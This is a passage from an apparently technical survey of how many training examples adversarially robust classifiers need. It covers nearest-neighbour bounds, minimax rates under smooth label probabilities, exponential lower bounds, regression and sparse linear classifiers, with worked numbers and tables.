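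r-consistency says what happens with unlimited data, not how much data is enough. In their overview of the field, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, likewise list the results on pruning and consistency separately from those that give error rates for a given number of examples. For one nearest neighbour on r-separated classes, a short argument gives a number.

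Suppose some training point of the correct class is at distance t from a test input. After an attack of radius ε, it is at most t + ε away, while every training point of another class is still at least 2r − ε away. The nearest neighbour therefore has the correct label if t + ε < 2r − ε, or

t < 2(r − ε).

If ε is half of r, a training point closer than r is enough.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses this argument to bound the number of examples. Its inputs have d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The separation radius is δ and the attack radius is δ/2, both measured in the sup norm.

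1. Cut the cube of possible inputs into N = ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of length δ, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. Two points in the same box are at most δ apart, so an attack can succeed only if the test input's box contains no training example.
2. Let p be the probability of one box. The chance that the test input falls into it and all n training examples miss it is p(1 − p)^n. This is at most p·exp(−np), which is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718.
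3. Adding up all N boxes gives a robust error of at most N/(en). This is 1% when n is about 37N.

An average robust accuracy of 99% therefore takes at most

37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples. With δ = 1/4 and d = 10, there are 4^10 boxes, or about a million, and the bound is about 39 million examples. The classes are then at least 1/2 apart, which is half the width of the cube, and the attack radius is only 1/8.

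| Coordinates | Examples for δ = 1/2 | Examples for δ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 592 |
| 5 | 1,184 | 37,888 |
| 10 | 37,888 | 39 million |
| 20 | 39 million | 41 trillion |

The bound gets much worse as the attack radius approaches the separation radius. Withstanding attacks of radius 0.9δ instead of 0.5δ requires the nearest training point to be within 0.2δ. With δ = 1/4 and d = 10, this takes 20^10 boxes and about 380 trillion examples.

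The bound is also larger for Euclidean attacks, because the diagonal of a box is √d times as long as its side. The boxes must therefore be smaller, which raises the bound from 39 million to about 5 trillion for the same δ and d.

However, only boxes that contain data count towards N. If the data occupy 1,000 of the million boxes, 37,000 examples are enough. So the bound can be much smaller for data near a low-dimensional surface.

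For photographs, the number of training images needed is still far too large to collect. Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least 10^31 images to bring nearest neighbours to within a Euclidean distance of about 1, based on how the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as the number of CIFAR-10 images grows.

Nearest neighbours still need fewer examples than a method that is only guaranteed to be right in a ball around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make this point about adversarial training. The balls can't have a radius above r without overlapping those of the other class. An attacked input can be t + ε away from its training point, so the balls cover it only if t is at most r − ε. Nearest neighbours also classify the space between the balls, so they can tolerate a t almost twice as large. In 10 dimensions, halving t multiplies the number of boxes by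 about 1,000.

### When the gap is small

Nearest neighbours needs training points close to the test inputs even in ordinary learning. If all we know is that the classes are r-separated, an unaltered input is guaranteed the correct label only when a training point lies within 2r of it. The attack reduces this limit to 2(r − ε).

In some cases the difference hardly matters. Suppose every coordinate of an input is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, all combinations are equally likely, and a coin toss has fixed each combination's label. Different combinations are at least 1/3 apart in the sup norm, so r = 1/6. Once a combination has appeared in the training set, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly under any attack smaller than 1/6. If it hasn't appeared, no method can do better than guess, even without an attack.

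With 10 coordinates there are about a million combinations. Any learner needs about 4.1 million examples to reach 1% standard error, while one nearest neighbour needs at most 4.8 million to reach 1% robust error. In every dimension, the second number is at most 1.18 times the first. But both numbers quadruple with every added coordinate, so robust learning needs few examples only in comparison with ordinary learning.

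The comparison is less favourable if the data fill the space instead of lying at isolated points. Covering them to within 2(r − ε) instead of 2r can take up to about (r/(r − ε))^d times as many boxes. At ε = r/2 this factor is 2^d, so for classes slightly more than 1/2 apart in 10 dimensions, the box argument gives about 38,000 examples for 1% standard error and 39 million for 1% robust error. These are upper bounds, so the real gap may be smaller. If ε is at most r/d, the factor is below 3 when d is at least 10.

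Prach and Lampert prove that robust learning can also need exponentially more examples than ordinary learning, even though the classes are far apart, when ordinary learning can rely on a feature that an attack can erase, such as a single coordinate that reveals the label.

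## Overlapping classes with smooth label probabilities

In many classification problems, the same input can have either label. Two patients with identical test results may have different diagnoses, so even the best classifier makes mistakes, and its boundary runs through inputs that occur in the data. On such data, adversarial pruning followed by nearest neighbours approaches the lowest possible robust error as the training set grows, but that result doesn't give the rate. Zhang and colleagues found the best achievable rate under Euclidean attacks when the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input.

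### Smoothness and the margin exponent

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the positive label. The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" wherever η(x) is at least 1/2. It has the lowest possible standard error, called the Bayes error. A classifier's excess error is its standard error minus the Bayes error.

The smoothness β limits how quickly η can change. For β up to 1, the condition is

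|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β

for some constant L. If L = 2 and β = 1, moving an input by 0.01 changes the probability by at most 2 percentage points. If β = 1/2, it can change by 20. For β above 1, similar limits apply to the derivatives of η.

The margin exponent α describes how little of the data lies near the 50% line:

P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

When α = 1, halving t halves this limit on the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of 50%. A larger α means fewer such inputs.

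For example, suppose inputs are spread uniformly over the unit square and η(x) is the first coordinate of x. Then β = 1 is valid. The inputs with η(x) within t of 1/2 form a strip of width 2t, so α = 1. The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" when the first coordinate is at least 1/2 and is wrong 25% of the time.

The classical rate for learning without an attack comes from Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*. If the data fill a region of d dimensions without very sparse or very dense spots, the best excess error after n examples is of order

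n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

This follows from a short calculation. A learner cuts the space into cells of width h and estimates η in each cell from about nh^d examples. The noise in the estimate is of order 1/√(nh^d), and the variation of η that the estimate misses is of order h^β. The two balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which leaves an estimation error of about δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)). The learner then predicts the less likely label mostly where η is within about δ of 1/2. This region contains a share δ^α of the inputs, and each such mistake raises the error probability by at most about 2δ, so the total increase is of order δ^(1+α).

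The exponents α and β can't both be large. If η crosses 1/2 within the region where the data lie and β is at least 1, η must change gradually near 1/2. The fraction of inputs with η within t of 1/2 is then at least of order t, so α is at most 1.

### What an attack adds

Zhang and colleagues measure the robust error relative to the ordinary Bayes error. Let B be the probability that the attack ball around a random input contains points to which the classifier gives different labels. They prove that, for every classifier and every distribution,

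½ (excess standard error + B) ≤ excess robust error ≤ excess standard error + B.

To see why, take an input whose more likely label has probability 1/2 + Δ.

- If the classifier gives the same answer throughout the attack ball, the attack has no effect. The input contributes equally to both excess errors.
- If the ball contains both answers, the attacker succeeds whatever the true label is. The error at this input is 1 instead of the Bayes classifier's 1/2 − Δ, so the excess is 1/2 + Δ, which is between 1/2 and 1.

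On the unit square, an attacker can change the Bayes classifier's answer on a strip of width 2ε, so B = 2ε. The classifier's robust error is 0.25 + ε + ε². At ε = 0.01, this is 1.01 percentage points above its error without an attacker, and no classifier has a lower robust error, even one built from the exact η.

A random shift of the same length raises the error much less. Suppose an input is positive with probability 51%. A shift that flips the classifier's answer regardless of the true label raises the error from 49% to 51%, but an attacker who knows the label can raise it to 100%. *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) shows that random shifts of length ε add a term of order ε^(β(1+α)) to the error. For β = α = 1 this is ε², or about 0.0001 at ε = 0.01, whereas the attack adds about 0.01.

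### The best achievable robust error

For given α and β, the lowest excess robust error that a learner can guarantee on every such distribution is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε).

The sampling term is the classical rate. The attack term ψ(ε) doesn't depend on the number of examples. It takes one of three forms:

| Condition | ψ(ε) | Example | Drop in ψ as ε goes from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
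| αβ < 1 | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | β = 1, α = 1/2 | 32-fold |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | ε·log(e/ε) | β = 2, α = 1/2 | 55-fold |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | ε | β = 1, α = 1 | 100-fold |

The proof of the lower bound looks at small regions where the more likely label switches. Suppose η is above 1/2 along a line except for a dip of width h, where it falls below 1/2 by about h^β. A classifier can treat the dip in two ways:

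- **Erase it.** The classifier predicts "positive" throughout and is wrong more often than necessary inside the dip. This adds about h^β × h = h^(β+1) to the standard error.
- **Retain it.** The classifier predicts "negative" inside the dip, which creates a boundary. The attacker then succeeds on all inputs near the boundary, at a cost of order ε.

Ignoring a dip of width h gives a lower robust error than following it when h is below about ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, a robust classifier should therefore ignore dips narrower than about 0.1, ten times the attack radius.

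The total effect of the dips depends on how many there can be. M dips of width h take up Mh of the space, and η is within about h^β of 1/2 there. The margin condition limits Mh to order h^(αβ), so M is at most of order h^(αβ−1).

When αβ is below 1, there can be many narrow dips. The worst case has as many dips as possible at the width where erasing a dip adds as much error as retaining it. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001, that means ten dips of width 0.01, each adding about 0.0001 to the error, for a total of about 0.001, or ε^(3/4).

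When αβ = 1, only a limited number of dips fit at each width. If β is above 1, a distribution can still have dips of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each dip wider than ε^(1/(β+1)) adds about ε to the total, and summing over these widths produces the logarithm. If β is at most 1, there is a minimum amount of data near every crossing of the 50% line, so the margin condition allows only a bounded number of crossings. When αβ is above 1, narrow dips are too rare to matter, and the total is about the same as for an ordinary boundary.

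These rates assume that the data fill the whole cube, so every boundary passes through populated space and the attack term is at least of order ε. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can place its boundary in the empty gap and make B zero. Audibert and Tsybakov show that the excess standard error falls exponentially with n when η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, as it can with such a gap.

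Zhang and colleagues also allow the smoothness to differ between coordinates. The harmonic mean of the smoothness values then determines the sampling term, while the attack term depends only on the least smooth coordinate. Making η smoother in the other coordinates reduces the number of examples needed but doesn't change the order of the attack term.

### When more data stop helping

With d = 2 and β = α = 1, as on the unit square, the sampling term is n^(−1/2) and the attack term is ε. At ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal when n = 10,000. If all constants are 1, the bound is 0.02 at that point and 0.011 with a million examples. More data beyond roughly 10,000 examples can at most halve the bound, because it never falls below 0.01.

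The same simplification gives the number of examples needed for a target excess error:

| Target excess error | Examples without an attack | Examples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 625 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1.1% | 8,300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | no number is enough |

The attack does not change how fast error falls as the training set grows, but it adds a fixed amount of error that more data cannot remove. When the target error is well above this amount, robust learning needs only a few times as many examples as ordinary learning. When the target is close to it, the ratio becomes very large, mostly because almost no classifier is that accurate under attack.

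Measuring error relative to the best achievable robust error, as Dan and colleagues do for Gaussian classes, would remove the fixed term from the comparison. But the rate above doesn't show how quickly a learner approaches that best error, because it gives the total only up to a constant factor. Once the attack term dominates, a learner that has reached the optimum and one with twice the excess error can both match the rate.

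The result also treats the dimension d as fixed, and its constants may grow with d. It therefore doesn't prove that the robust sample-complexity gap disappears in high dimensions. Even with the constants set to 1, the ratio for a 5% target at ε = 0.01 rises from 1.6 in two dimensions to 3.8 in ten. The number of examples that ordinary learning needs for this target also rises, from 400 to 64 million.

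### Robustness requires more smoothing

When αβ is below 1, a robust learner needs cells at least about ε^(1/(β+1)) wide, even if it has enough data for narrower ones. Narrower cells pick up small dips in the label probability, and fitting those dips adds more robust error near the new decision boundaries than it removes elsewhere.

Take d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants. With a million examples, the best cell width for standard error is 0.01. A classifier with cells of this width can retain about ten dips, which add about 0.1 to its robust error. With 1,000 examples, the best width is 0.1, and the classifier can retain about three dips, which add about 0.03. A learner that always uses the best width for standard error therefore becomes less robust in the worst case as its training set grows from 1,000 examples to a million.

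Zhang and colleagues prove that when β is at most 1, αβ is below 1, and the attack term dominates the sampling term, no learner can guarantee both the best standard rate and the best robust rate. But the tradeoff can be small. In their example, where ε shrinks like n^(−1/2), achieving the best standard rate multiplies the excess robust error by n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples.

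A learner can choose the cell width without knowing α and β. It can set aside part of the data, measure each candidate width's robust error on that part, and keep the width with the lowest error. If αβ is below d, this achieves the best robust rate. In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing the width by standard error made B rise sharply with the attack radius. Choosing it by robust error increased the excess standard error only modestly.

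Zhang and colleagues also tested this method on 569 breast cancer cases, using three measurements of cell nuclei. Its test error, averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained networks and 8.9% for adversarial pruning with nearest neighbours. This is a much easier setting than images because the data have only three features.

### Predicting a number instead of a label

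In regression, the learner predicts a number, so the correct answer can change gradually with the input. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, show that the best worst-case error is again the sum of the usual sampling error and the largest change in the true function's value within the attack's reach. Their method fits a function in the ordinary way, and then for each input predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest fitted values within the attack's reach.

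That result is about the largest error over all inputs. For the average absolute error, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, obtain the rate

n^(−β/(2β+d)) + ε^min(1,β).

With d = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the terms are equal at 100 million examples for regression, compared with 10,000 for classification with α = 1. Regression also needs less smoothing, because once the attack term dominates, the best cell width is of order ε rather than ε^(1/(β+1)).

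However, some smoothing is necessary when training values are noisy. Without an attack, a method can fit every noisy value exactly and still achieve the best rate for squared error, because the fitted function can have narrow spikes at the training points. An attacker can move an input onto one of these spikes. Peng and Yang (*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, 2026) prove that the worst-case robust error of such methods stops shrinking once nε^d is of order 1, when a typical attack ball contains about one training point. For ε = 0.01 in two dimensions, this happens at around 10,000 examples. With many more examples, the error grows because the attacker can choose among more spikes.

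In one simulation with 80 training examples, an attack of radius 0.05 raised the median squared error of a smoothing method from 0.07 to 0.16. The same attack raised the error of a method that fits the data exactly from 0.09 to 0.83.

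## Far-apart classes that still need exponentially many samples

The nearest-neighbour bound on the number of examples needed for r-separated classes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Prach and Lampert prove that no learner can avoid this growth in general, even when ordinary learning takes a single example. Their counterexample has well-separated classes and binary coordinates, two properties that allowed robust learning with few extra examples in other models.

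### A label with a faint copy

Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. The label function φ can be any function that assigns a label, +1 or −1, to each of the 2^(d−1) possible sign patterns. The last coordinate is δ times the label, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. For example, with d = 4, if φ gives the pattern (+1, −1, +1) the label −1, the input is (+1, −1, +1, −0.01).

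The learner doesn't know φ. Three facts about this family of distributions have short proofs.

**A perfectly robust classifier exists.** It replaces each of the first d − 1 coordinates with its sign, ignores the last coordinate and applies φ. An attack smaller than 1, in either the sup norm or the Euclidean norm, can't change any of the signs, so the classifier is always right.

**Ordinary learning is trivial.** The linear classifier that predicts the sign of the last coordinate makes no errors. A learner that isn't told which coordinate to read can identify it from one example, because only that coordinate has size δ.

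**Robust learning takes exponentially many examples.** An adversary with ε = δ can set the last coordinate to zero, which leaves only the sign pattern. If the pattern occurred in the training set, the learner can look up its label. If it didn't, the training data contain no information about its label, because φ can be any function. Averaged over all label functions, the learner is then wrong half the time. A training set of n examples contains at most n of the 2^(d−1) patterns, so the average robust error is at least

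½ × (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d.

Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. Then 2^d is at least 128n, and the average robust accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/128, or 50.8%. So for every learner, there is at least one label function on which its robust accuracy is no higher than 50.8%. This holds however much computing power the learner has, and the adversary doesn't need to know the classifier or φ.

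### 50,000 examples in 23 dimensions

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so log₂ n is about 15.6, which rounds to 16, and d is 16 + 7 = 23. There are 2^22 sign patterns, or about 4.2 million, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them. The table gives the best average robust accuracy at d = 23, which a learner reaches by looking up the patterns it has seen and guessing the rest.

| Training examples | Share of patterns seen | Best robust accuracy |
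|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.2% | 50.6% |
| 1 million | 21% | 61% |
| 4.2 million | 63% | 82% |
| 16.4 million | 98% | 99% |

At d = 23, one example is enough for perfect standard accuracy, while 99% robust accuracy requires 16.4 million. The number needed for robust accuracy doubles with each added coordinate, reaching about 17 billion at d = 33. The nearest-neighbour bound gives 155 million examples at d = 23, which is about nine times too high, but it grows at the right rate.

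The jump happens at attack radius ε = δ. If ε is below δ, the last coordinate keeps its sign, so the linear classifier is perfectly robust. The table applies from δ up to 1. At a sup-norm radius of 1, no robust classifier exists, as in the Bernoulli model.

A model can still look robust on its training data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a neural network with roughly N × d weights, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly classify N separated training examples under attack. For 50,000 examples in 23 dimensions, that is on the order of a million weights. Such a network would have a robust accuracy of 100% on the training set and about 50% on new inputs.

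Li and colleagues also study how large a network must be to be robust on new inputs. They use a similar distribution but replace the signs with a grid of several values per coordinate. A robust network has to reproduce an arbitrary labelling of the grid, so its size must grow exponentially with d, even though a plane separates the unaltered classes.

### How far apart the classes are

Two inputs with different labels differ in at least one sign, so for any δ below 1 they are exactly 2 apart in the sup norm. The classes are therefore r-separated for r = 1. No two inputs are more than 2 apart, so this is the largest separation the data allow in this norm.

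In the Euclidean norm, two inputs that differ in m signs and in their label are 2√(m + δ²) apart. The smallest such distance is 2√(1 + δ²), so r is just above 1. Without the last coordinate, r is exactly 1 in both norms, so the separation comes almost entirely from the signs. When δ is 0.01, an attack that erases the last coordinate can be as small as 1% of r.

The Euclidean separation is less impressive relative to the size of the data. At d = 23, two random inputs are typically about 6.6 apart, compared with a minimum of 2 between the classes, and this ratio gets worse as d grows. But the result doesn't depend on the relative separation being this small. Lange and colleagues point out that the inputs can instead come from an error-correcting code, a set of sign patterns chosen so that any two differ in many places. Some codes have about 2^(0.53m) patterns of length m, any two of which differ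 in at least a tenth of their signs. The minimum Euclidean distance between patterns is then nearly a third of the largest possible distance, and the labels can still be arbitrary. Lange and colleagues' example has no faint coordinate, so ordinary learning needs just as many samples as robust learning there, but adding one makes ordinary learning trivial again.

A plane also separates the two classes, but its margin is only δ, so it fails at ε = δ. The guarantee that order d examples suffice for linear classifiers therefore does not apply, since it requires a plane that withstands the attack. For separable linear data, the proof that robustness needs extra samples used attacks at the largest radius that a plane can withstand. Here, as Prach and Lampert note, robust learning already needs exponentially many samples at radii far below the largest that a robust classifier can withstand.

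### Why thresholding isn't enough

The preprocessing principle needs a map that undoes every permitted change. Thresholding the first d − 1 coordinates at zero and deleting the last one works for every ε below 1. The last coordinate has to be deleted because an attack slightly larger than δ can flip its sign. Robust learning then takes exactly as many examples as ordinary learning from the sign patterns alone, which is 16.4 million at d = 23. In the Bernoulli model, the thresholded data were as easy to learn from as the originals, but here the map deletes the only part of the signal that is easy to learn from.

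The number of extra samples that robustness requires on this distribution therefore depends on how hard φ is to learn. Separation guarantees that φ exists, and thresholding protects its inputs, but neither makes φ simpler.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses nearly the same distribution to show that robust classification can take exponentially more computing time than ordinary classification. It first gives an example like the Bernoulli model, where rounding the inputs is enough, and then uses the faint coordinate to show that rounding doesn't always work.

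Nakkiran also shows how to hide the faint coordinate. In this version, every coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so none stands out as weak, and the information lies in the differences within pairs of coordinates. Small differences, repeated over many pairs, encode the label, while large differences encode the bits from which a robust classifier has to compute the label. Because the label is repeated so often, the simple classifier withstands random noise of size ε in every coordinate, but an adversary can erase all the copies at once.

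### Are real label functions arbitrary?

The lower bound is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, by which all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling. Those theorems are true but matter little in practice, because almost all labellings of a large set are random noise.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real labels look like such noise. They used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets, including CIFAR-10, and counted the bits needed to store both the network and its mistakes. The compressed labels took far fewer bits than a plain list, which is practically impossible for labels drawn at random.

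This doesn't rule out the counterexample. Its labels are also highly compressible given the whole input, because the rule "take the sign of the last coordinate" replaces the entire list. But given only the sign patterns, storing 50,000 random labels takes about 50,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used ordinary networks, which may rely on faint features. A convincing test would compress the labels with a robust classifier instead.

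Adversarial training provides better evidence. The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained this way did far better than guessing on test images under attack, so some of the signal that survives the attack must be learnable from 50,000 images. Photographs can still resemble the example in a milder way, and Prach and Lampert found faint directions in CIFAR-10 that help ordinary classifiers. Nakkiran thinks a label function that is hard for every fast algorithm is unlikely in nature, and suggests that one that is hard for current networks would be more realistic.

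### Restrictions that bring the cost down

The smoothness condition from the previous section doesn't help here. Inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, so every φ satisfies the condition with β = 1 and L = 1/2.

A stronger kind of smoothness does help. Suppose φ is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of at most D signs. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) proves that, for fixed D and error, the number of random examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of coordinates. An earlier method needed roughly the D-th power of the number of coordinates. The constant in the new bound grows very quickly with D, so the improvement matters mainly in high dimensions.

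φ might also belong to a small family of functions. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, and they took this as evidence that a shortage of data isn't what makes robustness hard. Their argument covers families of up to about 2^d candidates, or 2 raised to a polynomial in d. Prach and Lampert allow 2^(2^(d−1)) label functions. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 2^(d−1), or 4.2 million at d = 23, so the two results are consistent.

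The family can also be infinite if its VC dimension is small. For example, φ could be a weighted vote of the 22 signs with unknown weights and an unknown cut-off, and the family of such votes has VC dimension 23. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof bounds the average robust error at 60 times the VC dimension divided by the number of examples, so 138,000 examples guarantee an average of at most 1%.

The calculation is simplest when φ depends on only a few of the signs. Suppose it depends on three of the 22, and the learner knows this but not which three.

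1. There are 1,540 ways to choose three signs and 2^8 = 256 ways to label their eight combinations, which gives 394,240 candidate functions.
2. The learner ignores the last coordinate, thresholds the others and keeps any candidate that fits all n examples.
3. Two different candidates disagree on at least one-eighth of all sign patterns. (In arithmetic modulo 2, each is a polynomial of degree at most 3, and so is their difference. Such a polynomial is either zero everywhere or nonzero on at least one-eighth of its inputs.) A wrong candidate therefore fits all n examples with a probability of at most (7/8)^n.
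4. The chance that any wrong candidate survives is at most 394,240 × (7/8)^n, which falls below 1% at n = 131.

With 131 examples, the learner thus has at least a 99% chance of finding φ exactly, and if it does, its classifier is perfectly robust at every ε below 1. 270 examples are enough when there are 10,000 signs instead of 22. Even a learner that knows which three signs matter needs about 30 examples for an average robust error of 1%, so having to find them doesn't add very many.

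| Label function, at d = 23 | Examples sufficient for 1% robust error | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 16.4 million | doubles with each coordinate |
| Weighted vote of all signs | 138,000 | proportional to d |
| Fixed by an unknown 128-bit key | 9,300 | none |
| Depends on three signs | 131 | logarithmic |

The third row uses the same argument as the three-sign case, with 2^128 candidates and a target error of 1%. It shows why having enough examples isn't always sufficient in practice. If a cipher computes the label from the signs and a secret key, a learner with unlimited computing power needs few examples, but in high dimensions no known method finds the key or an equivalent rule in a reasonable time. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* proves a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is computationally infeasible,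 in a suitably strong sense, then the task yields a cryptographic one-way function. According to the paper, it would be very surprising to find such a function in an ordinary image-classification task.

When φ depends on k of the m signs, the number of examples needed grows roughly like 2^k, so at k = 10 even a learner that knows the relevant signs needs about 4,000. Computation can also be a problem, because trying every set of k signs takes on the order of m^k steps. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), the best known algorithm for uniformly random signs reduces this to about m^(0.6k), which is still far too slow unless k is small.

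## Few relevant coordinates: sparse classifiers under sup-norm attack

In the counterexample of Prach and Lampert, robust learning needed few extra samples once the label depended on only three of the 22 signs. Linear classifiers can also benefit from sparsity. A sup-norm attack of radius ε lowers a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, so a classifier with weight on only a few coordinates can lose much less than one that uses them all. Guarantees based on the VC dimension don't reflect this difference, because they are of order d for linear classifiers whether or not the weights are sparse. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, instead used a measure that depends on the size of the weights.

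### Fitting random signs

Suppose we replace the labels of n training inputs with coin flips σ₁, …, σ_n, each +1 or −1. From a fixed family of functions, we then pick the one whose values match the flips best. The Rademacher complexity of the family is the average quality of this best match:

R = (1/n) · E[ max over f of σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_n f(x_n) ].

The complexity is zero for a family with a single function, because the flips cancel on average, and 1 for a family that can produce every combination of +1 and −1 on the n inputs.

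This number limits how much worse a function can do on new inputs than on its training inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the complexity of the losses. The inequality holds for all functions at once, so it covers whichever one the learner picks. Such a guarantee is called uniform convergence. If the loss is the worst one that an attack can cause, the inequality bounds the robust error. A common choice is a loss that falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at some margin ρ. The complexity of the losses is then at most 1/ρ times that of the scores.

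### What the attack adds

Yin and colleagues study linear classifiers whose weights have a p-norm of at most W. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of |w_j|^p, so it is the sum of the absolute weights for p = 1 and the Euclidean length for p = 2. If R is the complexity without an attack, they prove that the complexity under a sup-norm attack is at most

R + εW·d^(1/q)/√n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

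It is also at least R and at least a constant times the second term, so the result is tight up to a constant factor.

The extra term comes from the dual norm. Under attack, example i has a score of y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖₁. Multiplying each score by its coin flip and adding them up gives

w·(σ₁y₁x₁ + … + σ_n y_n x_n) − ε‖w‖₁(σ₁ + … + σ_n).

The first part is the same as without an attack. The second part lets the classifier fit the flips in a new way. When there are more minus signs than plus signs, weights with a large absolute sum lower all the scores together, which matches the surplus. The surplus of one sign among n flips is typically about √n. For a given p-norm W, the absolute sum is at most W·d^(1/q), reached when the weights are all equal in absolute value. The extra term is the product of ε, the surplus and this maximum sum, divided by n.

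For p = 2 the extra term is εW√d/√n. For p = 1 the factor d^(1/q) is 1, so the term does not depend on the dimension when the sum of the absolute weights is bounded.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend this to attacks measured in any r-norm. The attack adds at most

(εW/(2√n)) · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1),

and their lower bound for this term is smaller only by a factor of √2. The dimension drops out whenever 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. Against Euclidean attacks, a limit on the Euclidean length of the weights is therefore enough. Against sup-norm attacks 1/r is zero, so only p = 1 works.

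### The saving depends on the data

A limit on the sum of the absolute weights helps only if some classifier within the limit fits the data. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an absolute weight of 1/28 on each, for a sum of 28. If it is spread evenly over only 16 pixels, each absolute weight is 1/4 and the sum is 4.

If only the spread-out classifier is accurate, the learner has to allow an absolute sum of 28, and the attack term is as large as with a limit of 1 on the Euclidean length. If the 16-pixel classifier is accurate, the term is one seventh as large. Since the term is proportional to 1/√n, reducing it to any given size then takes 1/49 as many examples.

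Sparsity also affects the part of the bound that does not depend on the attack. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares robust-error bounds for four kinds of data, all with classes that some true weight vector separates even under attack. The table evaluates these four cases at d = 784, using the constants of Awasthi and colleagues. All nonzero entries have size 1, and "sparse" means 16 nonzero entries. Each cell gives the complexity times √n, split into the ordinary part and the attack part, with the limit on the weights just high enough to allow the true weights.

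| True weights | Inputs | Limit on the absolute sum | Limit on the Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 3,007 + 392ε | 784 + 392ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 61 + 8ε | 112 + 56ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 3,007 + 392ε | 112 + 392ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 61 + 8ε | 16 + 56ε |

Limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values gives the worse bound when the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, even under a sup-norm attack. It gives the better bound when the weights are sparse and the inputs are dense, even without an attack.

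The last column also shows when robust learning needs many more training samples than ordinary learning. With dense inputs, the inputs get longer as d increases, so both parts grow at the same rate and their ratio stays bounded. With sparse weights and sparse inputs, only the attack part grows. At d = 78,400, the last row becomes 78 + 8ε for the absolute sum and 16 + 560ε for the Euclidean length.

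Tsilivis and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on simulated data with 512 coordinates. Gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean length, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours a small absolute sum. When the true weights and the inputs were both dense, the two did about equally well without an attack. With adversarial training on few examples, robust accuracy fell from training to test data by over 20 percentage points more for gradient descent, although the bounds had implied little difference in this case. When the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, coordinate descent had no advantage. The choice of algorithm also stops mattering as ε approaches the largest radius at which the training data are separable, since only one separating plane is left at that radius.

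Yin and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen images, with ten runs per setting, and added a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. A stronger penalty reduced the gap between robust error on test images and on training images, though the paper shows this only in a plot and gives no figures in the text. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, because a penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero would eliminate the gap but make the classifier useless.

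In a second experiment, they changed the number of pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean length the same. They merged blocks of four pixels into one, which gives 196 pixels, or split each pixel into four with half its value, which gives 3,136. The difference between test and training error grew with the number of pixels. But for a linear classifier, the split images at radius ε are equivalent to the original images at radius 2ε, because four half-strength copies of a pixel need twice the total weight to produce the same score. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a higher dimension from that of a stronger attack.

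### Are these bounds sample requirements?

A high Rademacher complexity means that some classifier in the family does much worse on new inputs than on the training inputs, but the learner may never pick that classifier. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound applies to the complexity, not to the error of a trained classifier.

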